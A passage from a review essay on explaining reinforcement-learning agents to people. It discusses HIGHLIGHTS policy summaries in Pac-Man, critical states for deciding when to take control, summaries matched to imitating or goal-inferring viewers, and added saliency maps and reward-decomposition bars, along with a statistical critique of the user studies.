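The formula ignores how many of the actions are good. If going right at the junction were as bad as going left, the importance would still be 780, even though only one safe move would remain. Amir and Amir warn that the measure may make little sense with many possible actions, because the worst may be one that no agent would consider. For example, a car can nearly always swerve off the road, so nearly every moment of driving could look important. A poorly trained agent's Q-values may also fail to reflect a danger that a person would see at once.

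### From scores to a video

The program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and calculates the importance of each state as it comes up. Once it has five clips, it adds another only if the new state is more important than the least important state already included, whose clip it then drops. Each 40-state clip shows the important state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it, so viewers can see how the situation arose and what happened next.

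After adding a clip, the program skips the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap. A more important moment within those states can't get its own clip, so the final five clips are only approximately the most important moments.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds a check for near-duplicates. It compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one is more important. Suppose the least important clip in a summary shows Pac-Man reaching a power pellet (importance 300), and another shows an escape from a ghost (importance 780). If a similar escape with an importance of 700 comes up, the basic version would drop the power pellet clip to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the two escapes, keep the existing one and leave the power pellet clip in place.

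### Three agents and a choice between two

Amir and Amir trained three agents in the same way but for different lengths of time. The agent trained for 200 games scored 2,262 points on average, the one trained for 400 games scored 2,732, and the one trained for 2,000 games scored 3,826. Torrey and Taylor report about 250 points for random moves and 5,600 for a perfect game, so even the weakest agent played much better than chance.

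Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the rules of Pac-Man and had to pass a quiz. They then watched videos of two agents side by side, with both videos made by the same method, and chose the agent they wanted to play for them. The videos did not show the score. Each participant made nine choices, one for each of three pairs of agents with each of three kinds of video, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7. They earned $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct choice.

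In Experiment 1, 40 people saw three kinds of video, made from HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random points, or clips from the opening of play. The opening clips represented what a user would see if she watched the agent from the start until she ran out of time. In Experiment 2, another 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips.

Neither experiment had a group that saw no video. This matters less than in most prediction tasks, because the researchers randomized which agent appeared on which side, so people without a video could only have guessed and would have been right half the time. The lack of a group that saw the agents' average scores is a more serious omission, since anyone who knew those would have chosen correctly every time. The task measures what the videos convey, but people would not need a video to solve it.

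### How often people chose the stronger agent

The paper's charts show the share of correct choices, but its text gives the comparisons as odds ratios. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean if people chose correctly 60% of the time with the less helpful kind of video.

| Comparison | Experiment | Odds of a correct choice multiplied by | Accuracy, if 60% with the other video |
|---|---|---|---|
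| HIGHLIGHTS against opening clips | 1 | 12.09 | 95% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 | 78% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 | 82% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 | 89% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair only | 2 | 4.2 | 86% |

All five differences are statistically significant. (For the second row, the paper gives p = .001, but the test statistic it reports, χ² = 6.93, corresponds to about .008.)

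In Experiment 1, people did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips only when comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any video, while the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips. In Experiment 2, people did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS on all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version only for the two weaker agents. People had done unusually badly on that pair with the basic version, but the difference remained significant when the researchers added the data from Experiment 1.

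Opening clips were particularly misleading when participants compared the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The strongest agent seemed to take more risks early on, and one participant expected its "risky turns" to end its game first.

The small number of videos limits these results more than the number of participants does. Random clips could differ between participants, but everyone seems to have seen the same HIGHLIGHTS video of a given agent. A second run of the program might have picked less revealing clips. People who chose correctly between the two weaker agents with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV often mentioned that a ghost caught the weaker one in its video. Without that clip, the improvement might have been smaller.

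### Confidence and preference

People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In Experiment 1, they were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with opening clips on two of the three pairs. The comparison with random clips found two significant differences in confidence, in opposite directions. The paper attributes both to the easiest pair, but one presumably belongs to the hardest, and it is unclear which one. On the remaining pair, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy without a detectable change in confidence.

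The same mismatch appeared in Experiment 2, where people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised confidence over the basic version on both the hardest and easiest pairs of agents, but of these two, it detectably raised accuracy only on the hardest. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short video is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

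Participants also compared two videos of the same agent and rated which was more helpful, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is the strongest preference for HIGHLIGHTS. In Experiment 1, the median was 6 against opening clips and 5 against random ones. The preference was statistically significant only for the strongest agent, with medians of 7 (p < .001) and 6 (p = .009). This may be because that agent had more skills to show, such as luring ghosts towards a power pellet and then eating them, or because the weaker agents' Q-values were less accurate, so the program chose worse clips for them. In Experiment 2, participants leaned towards HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over the basic version for the middle agent, but not significantly (p = .1), and had no preference for the strongest.

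### Why a correct choice is not a prediction

Amir and colleagues later listed predicting an agent's performance and predicting its actions in unseen situations as separate measures, and placed the HIGHLIGHTS experiments under the first. Some participants explained that one player was eating ghosts, and others that it had cleared more of the screen. Either observation is a good reason to prefer an agent, but neither is enough to predict its actions, such as which way it will turn at the next junction.

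Conversely, someone might notice that an agent always heads for the nearest pellet and predict most of its moves, without knowing whether that strategy earns more points than another agent's.

The remark about the cleared screen shows that people could judge roughly how far an agent had got from the missing pellets, even though the researchers hid the score. Opening clips could not show this, because they covered only the first few hundred moves. Some of the highlight videos' very large advantage over opening clips may therefore come from the stage of the game they showed rather than the importance of the moments. The comparison with random clips is fairer, since those could come from any stage.

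### When to take over from a robot

A decision to rely on an agent in a particular situation comes closer to predicting its behavior. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people when they would take control from a program that played Pong or drove a car. They call a state critical if a random action would be much worse there than the best one, meaning that the best action value exceeds the average by more than a threshold t:

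maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t

At the invented junction, the three values average 630, so the gap is 270. If going right were as bad as going left, the average would fall to 380 and the gap would rise to 520. Unlike the HIGHLIGHTS formula, this one gives more weight to a state with only one good action. The researchers also considered choosing states where the policy strongly favors a few actions, but found the action values more reliable.

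For the driving study, they recorded 10,000 moments of each policy and took the 10% with the largest gaps. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states, using the network's internal representation, and showed the most critical state from each group.

For the Pong study, Huang and colleagues put together five sets of critical states by hand rather than taking them from a trained policy. One set was correct and each of the others contained an error, to test whether people would notice. A sixth group of participants saw no states and was told only that "this policy wins in 95% of cases". This is the closest thing to a no-example baseline in either paper, although the win rate is itself useful information.

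The 72 participants responded most strongly to a set in which the program made a wrong move. People who saw this set gave the program lower ratings for trust, willingness to deploy it and ability to manage without help than people who saw the correct set (p < .0001 for all three). They also chose to take control more often in two of the six test situations. Sets that left out a critical state or included an unimportant one did not significantly reduce trust.

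People who saw the correct set tended to take control less often than those who knew only the win rate, but the paper reports no test of this difference. Almost half of them still took control in a situation like one they had watched the program handle correctly. With about 12 people per group, the study could detect only large effects.

In the driving study, 60 people judged two trained policies. The better one crashed about once in 700 time steps and the worse one about once in 640. The worse one also failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. One group saw critical states, another saw a minute of continuous driving, and a third saw random states. No group went without examples. People then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

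Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = .001). The size of this difference depended significantly on what people had seen (F(2,777) = 5.30, p = .005). This test allows for some people being more cautious than others, but it seems to treat each person's 14 answers as otherwise independent, so it may overstate the certainty. The corresponding result for trust ratings was not significant (p = .1).

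Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states help people calibrate their trust. But people who had seen them were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, including the one that failed in simple traffic. The researchers defined appropriate trust as trusting the better policy more, and their main test combined all seven critical situations, so it does not show whether people took control in the situations where the worse policy would fail.

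### What high-stakes clips leave out

Huang and colleagues argue that people don't need to know what a policy does in every state, because in most states the choice of action makes little difference to the outcome. This is reasonable for a single decision, but small losses add up. An agent that loses 10 points in each of a hundred corridors loses more than one that makes a single 780-point mistake at a junction, yet a highlight video may show none of the first agent's mistakes.

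Clips of tense moments can also mislead viewers about how common those moments are. Five narrow escapes in a row might make a careful agent look reckless. Some Pac-Man participants based their choice on a single event, so Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Separate videos can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may look alike if they behave similarly in the states HIGHLIGHTS selects.

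*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes three agents trained to guide frogs across a road and a river in the game Frogger. One could see cars from far away and crossed the road so cautiously that 70% of the lives it lost were due to running out of moves, a weakness that no single dramatic moment would reveal.

The analysis covered 77 people, who watched different kinds of clips and said where each agent spent most of its time. The researchers scored the mismatch between these answers and the truth from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

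| Clips shown | Well-tuned agent | Cautious agent | Agent that avoided the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable moments | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Frequent states | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Frequently visited states showed ordinary behavior more accurately for all three agents, though still poorly for the cautious agent. They were much worse for judging which agents most needed help, with a mismatch of 0.73 against 0.03 for favorable moments. The favorable moments were states from which the agent expected high rewards. HIGHLIGHTS instead selects states with a large gap between the agent's best and worst actions, so this result is only indirect evidence about it. Later experiments compared HIGHLIGHTS with frequently visited states directly.

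## Predicting an agent's action in a state that was not shown

Someone can pick the better of two Pac-Man agents without being able to predict either one's next move. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested prediction directly by showing participants a small set of an agent's decisions and asking them to predict its actions in nine other states. On average, participants were right 33% to 45% of the time, compared with the 20% or 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also wanted to know how people get from the examples to a prediction, because the best choice of examples may depend on it.

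### Copying an action or inferring a goal

Lage's group considered two ways a viewer might reason. In imitation learning, the viewer looks for a shown state that resembles the new one and predicts the same action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the agent's goal and predicts the action that would best achieve it.

The two can lead to different predictions from the same summary. In an invented example, an agent on a strip of five tiles can step left, step right or stay, and viewers know that its reward depends only on the tiles' colors.

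| Tile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | white | white | blue | white | white |
| Action in the summary | right | right | stay | not shown | not shown |

A viewer who infers that the agent wants to be on the blue tile correctly predicts "left" for tile 4. An imitator who compares colors predicts "right", because tile 4 is white, like tiles 1 and 2, while an imitator who goes by position predicts "stay", because the nearest tile in the summary is tile 3. Imitation therefore gives a definite prediction only once we specify which similarities count.

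Lage and colleagues wrote a program for each kind of viewer. Their imitator works on a principle similar to the programs that stood in for participants in the image tasks. For each possible action, it gives a shown state the value 1 if the agent took that action there and 0 if not. It then finds values f for the other states such that each is an average over all the rest, weighted by their similarity v:

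f(s) = Σ v(s, s′) f(s′) / Σ v(s, s′)

The goal-inferring program models the reward in a state as a weighted sum of the state's features, such as the tile's color. It adjusts the weights until an agent that plans for this reward would encounter the features about as often as the agent in the summary does. It then plans with those weights to predict the action in a new state.

### Choosing examples for each viewer

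HIGHLIGHTS picks states by how much the choice of action matters in them. Lage's group instead picked the examples from which a simulated viewer would best reconstruct the agent's policy. When that viewer is the imitator, their method tries adding each possible state to the summary, recalculates the imitator's predictions for all the other states, and keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors. It repeats this until the summary is full.

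For the goal-inferring viewer, they adapted an existing algorithm called SCOT, which treats each decision as a constraint on the agent's reward. If the agent took action a in state s when it could have taken a′, the reward weights w must satisfy

w · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)] ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the amount of each feature that the agent can expect to encounter after taking a, with later steps counting for less. On the strip, every such comparison reduces to one statement, that blue is worth at least as much as white. Once a summary has established this, further examples add nothing. In an environment with more features there are more constraints, and SCOT looks for a small set of short sequences of play that together imply all of them.

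The strip also shows why the choice matters. If a three-tile summary shows tiles 2, 3 and 4, the imitator who goes by position correctly predicts the actions on tiles 1 and 5. If it shows tiles 1, 2 and 3, he predicts "stay" on tiles 4 and 5 and is wrong about both. The goal-inferring viewer predicts every action correctly with either summary.

The researchers compared the programs in three environments. One was a 9-by-9 grid of tiles in five colors, with rewards from −100 to 100. Another was a small Pac-Man maze with one pellet and one ghost. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which an agent sees six patient measurements and gives neither, one or both of two drugs. In averages over 75 runs, each program usually predicted unshown actions best from summaries made for it, and much less well from summaries made for the other program. The goal-inferring program was more accurate in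 the grid, and the imitator was more accurate in the other two environments.

There were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the goal-inferring program did about as well with the imitator's summary as with its own. In the HIV simulator, the imitator predicted many actions wrongly from one of the other program's summaries, but the policy it reconstructed earned nearly as much reward as the real one. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), an earlier simulation study by the same researchers, found that some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV worked fairly well despite a mismatch, but none did in the grid.

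### People with the same summaries

In the human study, 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw one summary, made for either the imitator or the goal-inferring program. About half predicted the agent's actions in the colored grid, and the rest did so in the HIV simulator. The researchers left out Pac-Man because people have expectations about it, and they disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements.

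The grid summaries showed 24 decisions as arrows on the tiles. The HIV summaries showed 12 decisions, each as a bar chart with the treatment written above it. Participants passed a quiz, practiced on three states and then predicted the agent's action in nine, with the summary still on the screen. They could earn a bonus of up to $1 for good predictions.

The table compares people with the two programs. Figures in brackets are the programs' accuracy on all states the summary left out, not just the nine test states.

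| Environment and summary | Imitating program | Goal-inferring program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for imitation | 67% (89%) | 33% (44%) | 45% |
| HIV, made for goal inference | 33% (76%) | 78% (91%) | 33% |
| Grid, made for imitation | 78% (63%) | 22% (20%) | 38% |
| Grid, made for goal inference | 11% (24%) | 100% (91%) | 37% |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the imitation summary (p < .001), though the difference was about one more correct answer in nine. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar chart, and only one person described a goal. This fits the idea that a summary works better when it matches the viewer's reasoning.

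However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the test states. Lage's group chose nine states on which a mismatch would clearly lower the programs' accuracy. On those states, the wrong summary lowered the imitating program's accuracy by 34 points (from 67% to 33%), but over all the unshown states it lowered it by only 13 (from 89% to 76%). The 12-point difference between people might also shrink on a typical set of states.

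The two HIV summaries also differed in format. The imitation summary showed 12 separate states, while the other showed four sequences of three consecutive states. Consecutive states probably look alike, so people who saw the sequences would have had fewer distinct cases to copy from. Since no group saw a random selection of separate states, the result can't show that choosing states with a model of the viewer works better than choosing them at random.

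In the grid, the two summaries worked equally well. (The paper gives p = .24, but its test statistic corresponds to .5 or more in a two-sided test.) Accuracy varied far more with how participants described their reasoning. The 27% who described a goal, usually reaching a blue square, were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% of the time for those who described imitation. The remaining participants gave descriptions too vague to classify. By subtraction, they also averaged about 27%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

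Goal inference is not necessarily the better strategy. People who look for a goal and find it will describe it clearly and predict well, but those who don't find one may write that they guessed and so be left unclassified.

People who described a goal did about equally well with either summary, but the goal-inferring program scored only 22% with the summary made for imitation. People could apparently infer the goal from examples that were not enough for the program, possibly because the summaries marked where the agent stopped. Several participants mentioned that it stopped on blue squares.

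Lage and colleagues conclude that people use different models in different contexts. The results support this, with 78% imitation in the HIV task and a leaning towards goal inference in the grid task. But it's unclear which difference between the tasks was responsible. The grid was easy to see as a whole and had obvious destinations. In the HIV task, people saw isolated charts and couldn't tell which measurements should be high or low, so they could hardly infer goals.

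### Teaching people how a car drives

In the HIV task, examples chosen for a viewer who infers the agent's goals did little to help people. An earlier study, *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), had some success with this approach using a less exacting model of the viewer. The researchers wanted people to anticipate how a simulated self-driving car would behave in new traffic situations. The car's driving style was a set of weights on five features, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and its distance from its goal. In each situation, the car took the path with the highest weighted total.

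They modelled a viewer who starts with many candidate sets of weights θ and updates her belief in each one after every path ξ that she sees:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ)

An exact reasoner sets P(ξ | θ) to zero unless ξ is the best possible path for θ, so she rules out any θ for which the path she sees is even slightly worse than the best. A single well-chosen example eliminated every wrong θ, so the program that chose examples for her showed only that one.

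People cannot tell a perfect path from a nearly perfect one, so the researchers made the viewer more forgiving. She compares the path she saw with the best path for θ, and d is the distance between them. In one version, she keeps θ if d is below a threshold and eliminates it otherwise. In the other, she gradually loses confidence in θ as d grows:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−λd)

The distance could be a difference in reward, a physical distance between the paths, or a difference in strategy, such as merging in front of the other car instead of behind it. These options gave five distinct models. For each model, a program chose up to ten examples one at a time, each time adding the one that most increased the simulated viewer's belief in the true weights.

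The researchers recruited 191 people on Mechanical Turk and analyzed responses from the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw the examples chosen under one of the five models or for the exact reasoner. Then, in each of six new situations, they picked which of four possible paths best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

For their comparisons, Huang and colleagues scored each answer as the participant's confidence if it was right and minus that confidence if it was wrong. They did not report percentages of correct answers for these comparisons. A participant who guessed among the four paths and always reported a confidence of 4 would average 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 4 = −2. The score can improve because people are right more often or because they are less sure of their mistakes, so we can't convert an improvement into a gain in accuracy.

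| Examples with the higher score | Compared with | p |
|---|---|---|
| Best forgiving model | Exact reasoner | .025 |
| Best forgiving model | Random situations | .23 |
| Random, covering every strategy | Random situations | .159 |
| Best forgiving model, covering every strategy | Random situations | .049 |

The best of the five models, which eliminated candidates by physical distance, beat the exact reasoner. Most of the others did not do much better than the exact reasoner, and the researchers chose this model after seeing the scores. A rough correction for testing five models would raise the p-value from .025 to about .13.

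Huang's team later added a group of 28 people who saw the self-driving car in eight randomly chosen situations. In two thirds of all possible situations, the other car did not affect what the self-driving car had to do, so most random examples revealed little about its driving style. Even so, the best model's examples did not significantly outperform the random ones.

The researchers found that people did well on strategies they had seen an example of. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. For example, someone who had watched the car merge in front of another car tended to assume that it always would.

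Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until the set covered every strategy, and tested this on 53 new people. Only the combination of coverage and the forgiving model beat random situations, and it barely did so. They acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses. The evidence for coverage alone is weaker than the reported p of .07 suggests, because the test statistic (F(1,107) = 1.82) corresponds to a p of about .18. The test situations were also split evenly between the strategies, which favors people who have seen all of them.

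In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) picked demonstrations that would differ strongly from what a viewer already expected. Compared with picking demonstrations without considering the viewer's expectations, this lowered people's performance on easy tests and raised it on difficult ones.

### Can predictions reveal how a person reasoned?

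Matching a summary to a viewer requires knowing how the viewer reasons. Lage's group inferred this from the answers participants wrote afterwards. One researcher sorted the answers and another checked the sorting, but more than half of the answers in the grid task were too vague to use.

The summary may also have influenced how people reasoned. In the published list of answers for the grid, people who had seen the goal-inference summary described goals 12 times and imitation 4 times, while those who had seen the imitation summary described goals 8 times and imitation 10 times. (The list labels 14 answers as imitation, although the main text counts 11.) The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p ≈ .09), but if it is real, people do not bring a fixed way of reasoning to the task.

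The predictions themselves might be better evidence of which kind of viewer a participant is, if the two kinds would often disagree. For the HIV imitation summary, one program got six of the nine test states right and the other got three, so they disagreed on at least three. Suppose a participant follows one of the two programs half the time and otherwise guesses among the four treatments. On a state where the programs disagree, she gives her own program's answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the other's with probability 0.125. Each answer that matches one of the programs shifts the odds toward that program by a factor of five. Starting from even odds, two answers that point to imitation and one that points to goal inference give odds of 5 to 1 for imitation, so classifying her as an imitator would be wrong for one such person in six.

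With the goal-inference summary in the grid, the programs disagreed on eight of the nine states. Under similar assumptions, that would usually be enough to classify a single participant with confidence, but Lage and colleagues did not report such an analysis.

The calculation assumes that people reason in only two ways and that the researchers know exactly how each one works. In the grid task, some participants copied the action from tiles of the same color, others copied it from neighboring tiles, and others followed the general direction of the arrows. A few thought that position mattered, although the instructions said that the agent went only by color. On the invented strip, a viewer who believes that the agent is heading for the middle would predict "left" on tile 4, as would someone who has understood that its goal is blue.

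In her thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), Sandy Huang compared several models of the viewer with participants' average confidence in each path. The five models of goal inference had correlations with the ratings of between 0.34 and 0.40. A model that copied from similar situations reached 0.40, so the driving data gave no good reason to prefer either kind of reasoning.

A hybrid model did better, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.61. It expects a path only if both goal inference and similar examples make it likely. Even the best version accounts for only 37% of the variation in average ratings. Huang devised the hybrid after noticing in the same experiments that coverage mattered, and did not test it on new participants. She suspected that people had overlooked the car's acceleration because they were only watching a video. If so, a model that is right about how people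 reason can still fail because it uses the wrong features.

*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* also suggests that people predict an agent's actions both by inferring its goals and by learning what it usually does. A combination of the two explained participants' predictions, even though participants reported the agent's preferences far more accurately than chance.

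A better test would use situations in which the two kinds of reasoning lead to opposite choices. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* describes a task in which people watch others choose between slot machines and then choose for themselves. Copying the other person's choices works if she likes the same prizes as the participant, but if she likes what the participant dislikes, copying leads to the worst machines. To choose well then, the participant must have worked out which prizes each machine gives.

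## Adding saliency maps, reward bars and altered frames to shown states

A policy summary shows what an agent does but not why. Three experiments by overlapping groups of researchers tested whether showing extra information with each state helps. They added heat maps of the pixels that influenced the agent, charts of the rewards it expected, and altered frames in which it would supposedly have acted differently. The heat maps gave most people little help. The charts and altered frames helped people name what an agent cared about, but did not make them more satisfied. None of the three experiments asked people to predict an agent's next action.

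### Four versions of one summary

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man from screen pixels. The regular agent's reward was the increase in the game score. The second agent received a reward only for eating power pills, which temporarily turn the ghosts blue and edible. The third received the same reward as the regular agent, plus an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it.

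Each participant watched summaries of all three agents in one of four versions. Two versions showed important states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked, and two showed states drawn at random from the agent's play, so common situations came up more often than rare ones. One version of each kind included heat maps. This factorial design can separate the effect of which states people see from the effect of the heat maps.

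Every summary was a video of five states, each with the ten states before and after it. The researchers measured a state's importance as the gap between its best and second-best action values, because the agents largely ignored some of the game's nine joystick positions and the lowest value could be meaningless.

The participants were 133 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 33 or 34 for each version. They played the game themselves, passed a quiz and then did two tasks. In one, they described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, from a list of six that included Pac-Man, power pills and ghosts. In the other, they compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play for them. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score.

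For the object question, participants gained a point for choosing Pac-Man or an object connected with the agent's goal. They lost a point for an unrelated object and lost half a point for one that was related to the reward but not the agent's focus. Two of the researchers had chosen the right answers beforehand, based mainly on how they had trained the agents, because nobody can directly observe which objects an agent relies on.

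### Following an action value back to the pixels

For an agent that plays from images, a saliency map is a heat map laid over the frame to mark the pixels that most influenced the agent's decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups saliency methods by whether they change parts of the image, use gradients or use an attention mechanism.

Huber and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the neurons in the layer before, then among the neurons before those, until it reaches the pixels. In the last layers of the network, neuron j receives the relevance

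R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) R_k

where R_k is the relevance of neuron k in the next layer and z_jk is the amount that j contributed to k's activation, counting only positive contributions. If a neuron with relevance 12 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, they get 9 and 3. Between the convolutional layers, the researchers instead gave all the relevance to the largest contributor. This concentrates the map on a smaller part of the screen, usually the area around Pac-Man. They colored the relevant pixels green.

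To check that the maps depended on what the network had learned, the researchers replaced its trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The maps changed, but too little when only the last layers were random. Those layers turn detected features into action values, so the maps showed roughly which parts of the frame the agent attended to but did little to explain why it went left rather than right.

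### Important states helped more than heat maps

The table gives the average object score, summed over the three agents, and the share of correct choices between agents.

| States shown | Heat maps | Object score | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing important states instead of random ones raised the share of correct choices by about 11 percentage points, averaged over the versions with and without saliency maps. Adding maps raised the share by about 6 points, and nearly all of that gain was among people who saw random states. Without maps, people who saw random states did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

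Huber and colleagues report the size of each difference as a rank-biserial correlation, r. If we pick one person at random from each of two groups, r is the probability that the first scores higher minus the probability that the second does. Without maps, the advantage of important states was r = 0.34 for the object score (p = .008) and r = 0.30 for choosing between agents (p = .014). An r of 0.34 means that the person who saw important states would score higher 67% of the time, counting ties as half. With maps, the advantage was larger for the object score (r = 0.58, p < .001) but smaller and not significant for choosing between agents (r = 0.13).

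Adding saliency maps to random states improved people's choices (r = 0.21), though the effect narrowly missed significance (p = .062). But the same maps roughly halved the object score. The paper reports this only as a lack of improvement because it used a one-sided test for improvement. The p-value of .965 corresponds to about .07 in a two-sided test, so there is some evidence that the maps did harm. Perhaps the green areas drew attention to whatever was near Pac-Man, such as ordinary pellets that the agent wasn't specifically pursuing.

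The result for important states also depends on a few videos, as in the original HIGHLIGHTS experiments. The researchers made ten random summaries in case one was unusually good or bad, but everyone who saw important states watched the same video of a given agent.

### A map that displays the answer

The best result for saliency maps on important states came from the written descriptions of the agents' strategies. A person outside the research team sorted the statements in these descriptions into categories. The researchers then added a point for each category that fitted the agent's strategy and subtracted one for each that contradicted it. With important states, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (r = 0.195, p = .088).

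Most of this improvement came from people who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. That answer earned a point for every agent, and people could read it directly from the green highlighting without necessarily learning anything that would help them predict the agent's behavior. Important states helped people identify the agents' different goals, but the saliency maps did not.

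In two earlier experiments, people were given saliency maps and tried to predict an agent's actions. According to Huber and colleagues, neither experiment found a clear advantage from the maps.

People often ignored the saliency maps. In the first task, fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. Some people found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what to look for.

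A few participants had taken a course in AI or done research in it. When choosing between agents, they averaged 2.25 and 2.5 correct out of three in the two groups with saliency maps, and 1.6 in the group with important states and no maps. Each group had only four or five such people, so these averages are little more than a reason to run another experiment.

After the first task, people's satisfaction with the summaries depended on which states they showed, not on whether they included saliency maps. People rated summaries of important states 3.63 out of 5 on average without maps and 3.52 with them, compared with 3.17 and 3.12 for random states. Both differences between important and random states were significant. After people had chosen between agents, satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the versions, even though important states without maps had improved their choices.

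### Splitting an agent's value into bars

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the heat map with a bar chart. An agent's reward often has several parts. A driving agent, for example, might earn points for speeding up, for changing lanes and for being in the right-hand lane. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate action value for each part c and chooses the action with the highest sum:

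Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The chart has one bar for each part. In this invented example, the agent is considering three actions on a highway.

| Action | Speeding up | Changing lanes | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go faster | 20 | 6 | 3 | 29 |
| Move right | 12 | 10 | 5 | 27 |
| Do nothing | 13 | 6 | 3 | 22 |

The agent goes faster. Compared with moving right, going faster gains 8 points from speed but loses 4 from changing lanes and 2 from the right-hand lane. The chart shows this trade-off, which someone watching the car could only guess at. Unlike a saliency map, it also shows the numbers the agent uses to choose.

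The tallest bar may not explain the agent's choice. If the agent expected 40 points from the right-hand lane whichever action it took, that bar would be the tallest but wouldn't affect the decision. To understand the choice, a viewer has to compare the bars across actions. Viewers could do this with the highway charts, but the Pac-Man charts showed bars only for the action the agent chose.

A reward bar also combines how much the agent earns from something with how often it expects to get it. A Pac-Man maze contains many ordinary pellets, so their bar can be tall even though each pellet is worth little.

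### Bars with still images, no bars with video

The experiment again had four groups, which saw either important or randomly drawn states, with or without reward bars. Septon and colleagues ran it separately with four highway-driving agents and three Pac-Man agents. After screening, 127 people remained in the highway experiment and 159 in the Pac-Man experiment. For each agent, participants answered questions about pairs of rewards, such as whether it gave more weight to power pills, to ordinary pellets, or the same weight to both. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

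People with reward bars did significantly better than people without them in both environments (with random states, for example, p = .014 on the highway and p < .001 in Pac-Man). Important states helped in Pac-Man when there were no bars (p = .002) but had no significant effect on the highway. For people with bars, the choice of states made no significant difference in either environment.

However, the groups with bars saw still images, while the groups without bars saw short videos. The researchers thought that bars would be hard to read beside a moving picture, since the values change from one state to the next. The comparison therefore shows that stills with bars worked better than videos without them for these questions, but not how much of the difference came from the bars.

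The still images probably don't account for the whole improvement, because a single frame without bars shows very little about an agent's priorities, and some participants said they used the bars. Losing the video may even have made the bars look less useful than they are. But a still image directs attention to the moment of decision, and people can study it for as long as they like. Including a group with still images and no bars would have shown how much the still format mattered. A group that saw bars on a paused video would have shown whether bars help people who can also see the agent move.

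The same problem affects the finding that the choice of states stopped mattering once people had reward bars. People may have got everything they needed from the bars, as Septon and colleagues suspect. But important states may also be much less useful when shown as stills. One participant who watched the videos described Pac-Man going for a power pill, eating it and turning back, and a single frame of him near the pill does not show whether he did that.

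The comparison between important and random states is sound within each format, because both groups saw videos or both saw stills. But the effect of the bars cannot be separated from the effect of the format. This also makes it hard to conclude that bars are better than saliency maps, since Huber's group had shown its maps on video.

The Pac-Man questions favored the bars for another reason. The researchers determined each agent's preferences from its Q-values and its actions over several full games. The bars displayed Q-values, so people with bars saw some of the evidence the researchers had used to determine the right answers. In the highway experiment, the listed order of preferences followed the rewards that the researchers had set during training, which makes that experiment's smaller effect more informative.

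The paper singles out two agents that each had preferences of similar strength. One was a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The other was a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pellets.

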